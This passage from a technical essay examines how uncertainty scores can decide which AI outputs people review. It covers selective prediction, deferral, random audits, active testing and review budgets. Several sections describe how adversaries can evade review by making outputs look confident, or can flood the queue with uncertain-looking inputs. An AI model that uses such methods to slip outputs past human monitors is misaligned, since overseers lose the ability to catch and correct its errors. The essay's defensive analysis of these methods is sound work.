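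Their theory covers tasks with two classes. Suppose that images of a certain kind belong to class A with probability $z$, and that the network gives A a probability of $\alpha$. In ordinary training, the average loss is lowest when $\alpha=z$. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the right class by $\beta$. The average loss becomes

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

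Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta}=\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best value of $\alpha$ is 0.82. Entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, so the network is less confident than the data justify.

Ledda and colleagues conclude from this that adversarial training makes it harder to raise uncertainty to its maximum in a two-class task, because the decision boundary, where uncertainty peaks, is harder to reach. They also conclude that lowering uncertainty to a given level becomes harder, because the network starts from a higher level. The proof shows only that the starting level is higher, so experiments are needed to find how far an attacker can move uncertainty from there.

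They measured this range directly by running two attacks on each image, one to raise entropy and one to lower it, and subtracting the lower result from the higher. They did this for 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 the average range was between 0.34 and 0.92, or 15% to 40% of the highest possible entropy. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, or 20% to 33%. These figures leave out one CIFAR-10 model whose design may have interfered with the attack and made the model look safer than it was.

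All 23 classifiers had adversarial training, so these results alone don't show what the training achieved. The direct comparison comes from the system that labels pixels, where the average range was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The two networks also had different designs, which may account for some of the difference.

In another experiment, closer to a review queue, Ledda and colleagues mixed 800 images from unfamiliar classes with 8,000 familiar ones, attacked only the unfamiliar images to make them look certain, and ranked all the images by entropy. For five of the six adversarially trained models, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. They see the limited fall in most models as a sign of robustness, since a small change can make an undefended model more certain about every unfamiliar image than about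 any familiar one.

Adversarial training preserved some information in the ranking as a whole but hardly any at the top, where a reviewer who can check only a few images would use it. Average precision is the share of unfamiliar images among those checked so far, averaged over the points at which the reviewer finds another one. It fell from between 0.30 and 0.39 to between 0.07 and 0.13, while a random order would give about 0.09.

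The training also left most of the models underconfident even without an attack, in one case by 39 percentage points on average. This does no harm if a team only uses the scores to rank outputs, but a team that reviews everything below a fixed confidence level will fill its queue with correct outputs.

The study's scope is also narrow. Ledda and colleagues measure uncertainty only by entropy, because the available adversarially trained models were single networks, not ensembles. They use one main method of attack and do not test language models. They describe their theory as a guide to further research and caution against treating their ranking of models as a definitive benchmark.

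Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, trained ensembles specifically to protect mutual information from attack. During training, they altered each image by a random amount in the direction that would lower mutual information, then penalised the ensemble unless mutual information rose in proportion to the size of the change. The ensemble thus learned to become more uncertain when an image was altered in the direction an attacker would choose.

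Everett and colleagues judged the result by how well the ensembles detected unfamiliar images while raising false alarms on at most 1% of familiar ones. At that level, ordinary ensembles often failed to flag even pure random noise. Their method raised the score from near chance (0.5) to at least 0.75. Accuracy fell by no more than 2% in most experiments, but by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on a subset of ImageNet. They were mainly interested in images that nobody had attacked, so the gain is mostly evidence of better uncertainty estimates in ordinary use.

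### When the opponent can learn the ranking rule

An opponent doesn't need to see the review policy to learn it. If the service displays confidence scores, they can watch how a score changes as they alter an input. If it hides the scores, a delay or a follow-up question may still show which submissions went to a person. Keeping a model's weights secret also gives limited protection. Penrod and colleagues trained a substitute to imitate each target model's answers and attacked the substitute, without ever using the target's weights. It is less clear how well this works for lowering uncertainty, which Ledda and colleagues left for future work in 2023.

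An opponent needs far fewer submissions to hide one error than to flood the review queue. In the first section's example, a team reviews the 1,000 least certain of 10,000 outputs and finds 300 errors. If an opponent adds 500 correct outputs that look less certain than all the others, those outputs take up half of the reviews, and the team finds only about 150 of the errors. Blocking the queue completely takes 1,000 such outputs, one for each review, and the team then finds none. To get one harmful output past the reviewers, the opponent only has to make that output look more certain than the cutoff.

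A team might respond by also checking outputs that look unusually certain. This would have worked well against the stronger attacks in Smith and Gal's test, where attacked photos nearly always had lower entropy than normal ones. But an attacker who learns of this check can aim for an ordinary level of confidence instead. Ledda and colleagues describe an existing attack that gives each input a random confidence target. It does less damage than pushing confidence to the extremes, but the resulting scores look more natural.

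The ranking can still find errors on inputs the attacker doesn't control. Disguising their own submissions doesn't change the scores of other people's, so the ranking works as well for ordinary users' errors as it did before. Flooding removes this benefit by using up the reviews, and changing the system prompt does so by altering the scores. A low uncertainty score is therefore weak evidence that an output is safe when the person who supplied the input could gain from an error.

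## How to divide scarce human review

Ranking by uncertainty may still be the best way to assign most reviews, even if an attacker can evade it. This depends on how much harm each review prevents on average, which a team can estimate.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an output is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong output does harm $h$, and a reviewer who sees it corrects it with probability $r$. One review then prevents harm of $p\,r\,h$ on average. If reviewers are equally good at correcting uncertain and confident errors, a review is worth the same in either group when

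$$\frac{h_{\text{confident}}}{h_{\text{uncertain}}}=\frac{p_{\text{uncertain}}}{p_{\text{confident}}}.$$

In the first section's example of 10,000 outputs, 30% of the uncertain outputs and 1% of the confident ones were wrong. If all errors do the same harm, every review should go to the uncertain group. The two groups should get equal effort when a confident error does 30 times as much harm as an uncertain one. Confident errors may well do more harm, because people are more likely to act on them, but 30 times as much would be a large difference.

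The relevant error rates are those of the next cases to be reviewed, not the group averages. If 40% of the 500 least certain outputs are wrong and 20% of the next 500 are, the ratio falls from 40 to 20 as reviewers work down the list.

An opponent who can repeat an error changes the calculation. Suppose that correcting an error also blocks its reuse, that each use does the same harm, and that an opponent would find a given confident error with probability $q$ and use it $k$ times. Reviewing a confident output is then worth as much as reviewing an uncertain one when

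$$0.01\,(1+qk)=0.3,$$

so $qk$ must be 29. An opponent who was certain to find the error would have to use it 29 times, and one with a 10% chance would have to use it 290 times. With a 10% chance and 1,000 uses, reviewing a confident output is worth more than three times as much as reviewing an uncertain one.

That calculation overstates the value of reviewing confident outputs, because an opponent needs only one of the 90 confident errors. If reviewers find and fix ten, someone trying ordinary inputs needs 125 attempts on average to hit one of the other 80, up from 111. Fixing scattered errors therefore hardly slows an opponent. Review helps much more if it leads to a fix for a whole failure region or catches the error an opponent is already using.

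### Selective prediction

Under selective prediction, a system's answer stands if its confidence is at least some threshold $\tau$, and a person handles the case otherwise. Researchers judge such a rule by plotting the error rate among accepted answers against the share of cases sent to people. If $c$ is the share accepted, $a$ the accuracy of accepted answers and $a_h$ the accuracy of the people who handle the rest, the combined accuracy is

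$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h.$$

In the example, sending the 1,000 least certain outputs to perfect reviewers raises accuracy from 96.1% to 99.1%. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 98.1%. If they are right only 70% of the time, accuracy stays at 96.1%, because the system was already right on 70% of those outputs.

Recent studies of language models give very different break-even ratios. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) treats a long chain of reasoning as a sign of uncertainty. Sending the 7.5% of queries with the longest reasoning to a person cut a Qwen3 model's error rate from 3% to 1%. Length was a weaker signal for OpenAI's o3. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that classifies clinical notes and holds back 27.7% of its outputs for review, which cut the number of wrong outputs that went through unreviewed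 from about 1,425 to 564.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer. For two agents, the table compares the less confident half of the answers with the more confident half. Some rates were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

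| System | Share sent to people | Error rate among cases sent | Error rate among cases accepted | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, long reasoning | 7.5% | about 28% | 1% | about 28 |
| Orthopaedic notes | 27.7% | 62% | 16% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, patient records | 50% | 39% | 16% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, patient records | 50% | 34% | 21% | 1.6 |

The shares differ, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, and Qwen3's is rough because the error rates are rounded. But for GPT-5.4, confident cases deserve as much review as uncertain ones if their errors do only 1.6 times as much harm. A team that accepted the confident half unchecked would let through errors in one in five of those cases.

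Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall accuracy (72.5% and 72.8%), but Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60). With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, reaching a target accuracy of 76% required human review of 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. Across the 16 agents, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the selection criterion except sending every case to a person.

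A threshold also tends to look better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if its lower confidence limit, not just its average, was above the target. Across a range of targets, 46% passed when the threshold just met the target on the first half, and 95% passed when it had to exceed the target by five percentage points. One agent, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2% while sending 10.9% of cases to people, but its lower limit was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it pass, because they would have seen too few of its errors.

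### Learning to defer

Selective prediction considers only how likely the system is to be wrong. Learning to defer also considers how likely the person is to be right, and sends a case to them when

$$P(\text{person right}\mid x)-P(\text{system right}\mid x)$$

is large enough to justify the cost of a review. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being right on one case and a reviewer has 55%. On another, the system has 90% and the reviewer 99%. Selective prediction would send the 60% case to the reviewer, who would probably do slightly worse. Learning to defer would send the other.

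In an early study, *Predict Responsibly* (2017), this approach was more accurate than plain rejection at every rate of deferral when the simulated decision-maker had extra information but was unreliable for some groups. Uncertainty estimates still help when added to a learned rule. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added one to a rule for finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, which then reached the same F-score while sending 36% of patients to doctors instead of 69%.

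*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule for deciding when to defer to clinicians instead of relying on an existing diagnostic system, without changing that system. The method uses the system's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to estimate whether the system or the clinicians did better at each score. It then smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule. A setting controls how heavily missed disease is weighted relative to false alarms.

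A simulation on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England compared the combined system with the usual process, in which two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. The combined system found as many cancers, while the number of women called back for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the deferred scans.

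For tuberculosis screening, the rule improved three of five commercial systems but not the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a far more flexible one directly to the test data. Even that gained almost nothing, so those systems' scores evidently did not show when a radiologist would do better.

### Evidence from the field

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* tested a related approach on past scans. The AI system alone found fewer cancers than a radiologist and raised more false alarms. But when it decided only the 63% of cases where its confidence was high and left the rest to the radiologist, the share of cancers found was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the radiologist alone, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was one percentage point higher.

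*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) then studied this kind of system in use at 12 German screening sites. The system labelled some scans normal, and it prompted radiologists to look again if they saw nothing suspicious on a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. These figures are adjusted for differences between radiologists and between scans, but the study was not randomised, since radiologists chose when to use the system.

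Because two radiologists still read every scan, the study also shows what a team would miss by skipping the cases where the system was confident. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 women whose scans the system labelled normal, or about one in 5,800, and in 2,836 of the other 199,763, or one in 70. The second rate is about 83 times the first, a much higher ratio than for the language models above. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of the group without AI if nobody had read the scans labelled normal.

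Mammogram screening has two advantages that a team monitoring a public chatbot lacks. Nobody chooses the images to fool the system, and a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious finding is cancer.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers sometimes overturn right answers. If this happens to a fraction $f$ of right answers and does as much harm as any other error, the value of a review becomes

$$p\,r\,h-(1-p)\,f\,h.$$

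If a reviewer corrects 90% of errors ($r$) and overturns 2% of right answers ($f$), each review removes an average of 0.256 errors in the uncertain group but adds 0.011 in the confident group. For every 1,000 confident outputs, the reviewer would correct nine errors and overturn about 20 right answers. Getting a second opinion before overturning a confident output would prevent most of this damage and add few reviews, because reviewers would rarely want to overturn one.

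Cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for the reviewer. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested this with a second language model as the reviewer. The main model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts and the second on 87.5%.

| Share of least confident answers sent to the second model | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.7% |
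| 10% | 93.4% |
| 50% | 87.7% |
| All | 87.5% |

Sending 10% of prompts to the second model appeared to help slightly, though a gain of eight prompts could be chance. Sending half lowered accuracy by five points. Sending a random half would have given about 90.1% accuracy, so choosing prompts by confidence was worse than choosing them at random. The two models did about equally well on the confident half, and nearly all of the second model's disadvantage was on the uncertain half, where the main model needed help most.

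People may do better than this second model but have similar limits. AISI warns that complex code and scientific analyses can be too difficult or slow for human supervisors to evaluate accurately. A reward model trained on the supervisors' mistakes can learn to reward subtly wrong work.

Reviewers' mistakes are also easy to confuse with confident errors by the system. In one test in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, the model gave the human label a very low probability for 45 film-review sentences. On inspection, about three quarters of those labels were wrong. A team that looks for surprising cases should therefore check the label before counting a case as a model error.

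### Effects on different groups

Deferral can widen the gap between groups of people even when it improves average accuracy. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five image and text datasets to test classifiers that abstain when unsure. They grouped the examples in each dataset by the right answer and a misleading cue, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.

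When a classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on the least certain half of cases raised its accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The worst-served group's error rate was therefore 1.5 times the next group's before abstention and five times afterwards. In a test of predicting hair colour from photos of faces, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more, because its more confident predictions for that group were more often wrong.

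A review queue based on uncertainty can miss confident errors that follow a pattern. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients may not have been treated yet, so they have the most to lose from a missed diagnosis, but the queue would put them last.

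Other groups may face too many reviews. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that predictions are often less certain for under-represented groups, so abstaining on uncertain cases can add to existing inequality. Waiting for a person can also do harm. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) gives the examples of a defendant who stays in jail until another hearing and a patient who undergoes invasive tests.

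These gaps do not always appear. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts how students will answer questions and abstains on about 20% of its predictions. It abstained on 19% to 22% of predictions for girls, boys and students who gave no gender, but the rate rose from 15% to 18% in Years 5 to 8 to between 22% and 29% in Years 9 to 11. In Dvijotham and colleagues' mammogram study, the deferral rule sent more scans from women over 70 to radiologists, who did better than the AI system on that group, although the rule had no access to patients' ages.

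Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on all of them. This training method requires group labels. A team with such labels can also compare the share of each group's cases it sends to reviewers and the error rate among each group's accepted cases. To measure the error rate, the team must check some accepted cases from each group.

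### Random audits of confident cases

A random audit checks confident cases chosen by chance. If a fraction $p$ of them are wrong, the chance that $n$ checks find no errors is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 checks, this falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

If 300 checks find no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such cases are wrong. Whenever an audit finds no errors, this limit is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks.

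The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. An error rate just under 1% would still leave nearly 90 errors among 9,000 confident outputs, and an opponent needs to find only one. If the opponent repeatedly sends the input that caused it next month, the error rate among confident outputs can rise to almost any level, even if this month's audit found no errors.

Continuing audits do limit how often an opponent can repeat an error. Suppose a team checks a random 300 of every 9,000 confident outputs, or one in 30. The chance of checking at least one of $k$ copies is about

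$$1-\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^k.$$

The chance that a random audit selects at least one copy of an attack is 3% for one copy, 29% for ten and 95% for 90. Making an output look more certain doesn't help the attacker, because the audit ignores the uncertainty score. Random audits are therefore a reasonable defence against high-volume abuse, provided reviewers recognise the failure and the team can block it, but a poor defence against an attack that has to succeed only once.

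Auditors should not know that the system was confident. In the German mammography study, radiologists who used the system spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on scans with no label. Among scans the system rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the scan's two readers used the system, and 2.3 when neither did and so neither saw the label. The label may have made radiologists less careful. But there were few cancers (20 and 25), and radiologists chose which scans to read with the system, so the difference may have another cause.

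### Active testing

A team that checks mostly uncertain outputs will see a much higher error rate than the system's average. Active testing corrects for this. It chooses informative cases to label, then weights each result so that the estimated error rate is unbiased.

Suppose a team checks 900 of the 1,000 uncertain outputs and finds 270 errors, then checks 100 of the 9,000 confident ones and finds one. The raw error rate in the sample is 27.1%. But each uncertain case in the sample represents about 1.11 outputs, and each confident case represents 90. Weighting the errors accordingly gives 300 + 90 = 390 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 3.9%, which is the correct rate.

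This estimate is unbiased but unstable. It would have been 3.0% if the 100 confident cases had contained no errors, and 4.8% if they had contained two.

*Active Testing* (2021) applies the same idea when a team picks cases one at a time and updates its choices along the way. Suppose the team will check $M$ of $N$ cases. For the $m$-th pick, let $\rho_m$ be the chance that a purely random pick would have chosen that case, divided by the chance that the team's method gave it. The weight on that result is

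$$v_m=1+(\rho_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

The estimate is the average of the weighted losses. If all picks are random, each gets a weight of 1. In a large pool, an early pick that was a tenth as likely as it would have been under random selection gets a weight of about 10.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* found that this method cut the error in estimating a model's performance on text classification by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. But *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* found that adaptations of it were no better than random sampling when models write longer answers. The method uses a second model to guide the choice of cases, and that model can be confident about questions that are hard for the target model. Those questions are then unlikely to be selected, and get a very large weight when they are.

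The paper's own method, which divides the labels among entropy groups as described earlier, needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. Its starting point is a classical rule called Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to

$$N_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)},$$

where $N_g$ is the group's size and $p_g$ its error rate. In the 10,000-output example, the values are 458 for the uncertain group and 895 for the confident one. With 1,000 reviews, the most precise estimate of the overall error rate comes from 339 uncertain cases and 661 confident ones. Its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a random sample.

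A team should use two thirds of its reviews on confident outputs if it wants to measure the error rate, but none if it wants to correct as many errors as possible. Splitting 1,000 reviews between 339 uncertain outputs and 661 confident ones would find about 108 errors, compared with 300 if the team reviewed only uncertain outputs.

### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Most teams want to correct errors, know how many remain and find exploitable weaknesses, so they need to divide their reviews among all three goals. One possible split for the 10,000 outputs is 600 reviews of the uncertain group, 300 random audits of the confident group and 100 reviews of failures proposed by an adversarial search. The table assumes perfect reviewers, errors spread evenly within each group, and a search in which a quarter of the proposed failures are real. A quarter is close to the success rate of the people Attenberg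 and colleagues paid to fool a classifier.

| Part of the budget | Reviews | Errors found | What else it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain outputs | 600 | 180 | An estimate of the error rate in this group, if chosen at random within it |
| Random audit of confident outputs | 300 | 3 | An estimate of the confident error rate, and a good chance of noticing an error repeated 90 times or more |
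| Results of an adversarial search | 100 | 25 | Examples of what an opponent could exploit, and a test set for the uncertainty estimate |

The split finds 183 errors among the ordinary outputs, compared with 300 if all the reviews had gone to the uncertain group, so the audit and the search reduce the number found by 117. The reduction would probably be smaller if reviewers chose the 600 least certain outputs, which should contain more than their share of the group's errors. However, choosing them by rank would mean giving up the estimate for the group.

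If an audit finds three errors in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the confident error rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. In a group of 9,000, that is between about 20 and 260 errors. Narrowing the range requires a larger audit.

The adversarial part is worthwhile if fixing the 25 failures prevents at least 117 later errors, or about five per failure. This is easy to reach if the failures are of different kinds and an opponent is active. If all 25 belong to one failure region, a single fix has to prevent all 117 errors. In the first section's example, an opponent repeated an error 1,000 times. Against such an opponent, a 12% chance of finding and fixing the right weakness would be enough. But KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the ring attack and new versions of the attack still worked, so a team should attack the fix again before counting the failure region as closed.

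These figures cover only reviewers' time. The search also takes computing and expertise, which could cost more than the 100 reviews. If there is no opponent or optimiser, those reviews would do more good in the uncertain group. The random audit is worth keeping even then, because it would reveal whether confident outputs were getting worse. Once an audit finds errors that share a feature, reviewers can use a bandit search to look for more of them, though its results no longer give an estimate of the overall error rate.

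Fixed shares also limit queue flooding. An opponent who submits thousands of uncertain-looking outputs can take up the 600 reviews but not the other 400.

### When uncertainty can lead

A team can use uncertainty estimates to assign most of its human review when known exploits rank high in uncertainty, confident outputs contain little shared error, no opponent chooses the inputs, and reviewers are reliable on the cases they get. The team can test, or at least investigate, each condition.

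To test the ranking, a team can mix known exploits into an ordinary batch and count how many land above the review cutoff. The exploits should come from an adversarial search, including some attacks that try to lower the uncertainty estimate. Attacks that stop as soon as the answer changes can make the estimate look better than it is. If 20 exploits of different kinds all land above the cutoff, up to about 14% of similar exploits could still fall below it, by the same calculation as for a random audit. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning would have failed this test, since they often stayed above 99% until just before a loss.

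To measure the errors its models share, a team needs correct answers from outside the models. It uses them to check a random sample of outputs on which the models agree, then compares the error rate with the rate among disputed outputs. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, 9% of unanimous verdicts and 37% of disputed ones were wrong, a break-even ratio of only about 4. A team with a single model can use outputs that stay the same across repeated samples in place of unanimous ones.

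The team can judge whether an opponent chooses the inputs mostly by asking who submits them, whether those people gain from an error, and whether they can see the confidence score or tell when a person has stepped in. Training against a reward model also counts as having an opponent, because the optimiser moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. The random audit can give a warning that an opponent is present. In the example where an opponent added 1,000 copies of one input, the error rate among confident outputs rose from 1% to 11%, so 300 checks would find about 33 errors instead of three.

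Mixing unmarked cases with known answers into the queue tests whether reviewers help. These cases should come from the uncertain range, because accuracy on easy cases is a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. Reviewers help only if they beat the system's own accuracy in that range, which was 70% in the example. If they get 80 of 100 test cases right, their true accuracy is probably between 71% and 87%, which is just high enough to conclude that they help.

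The remedy depends on which condition fails. If review is unreliable, better reviewers or a second opinion can help. If confident outputs contain many shared errors, more of the budget should go to random audits and to any groups in which the audits find errors. If known exploits rank low or an opponent chooses the inputs, uncertain cases should still get some reviews to protect ordinary users, but adversarial search should get a growing share of the budget until it stops finding new kinds of failure.
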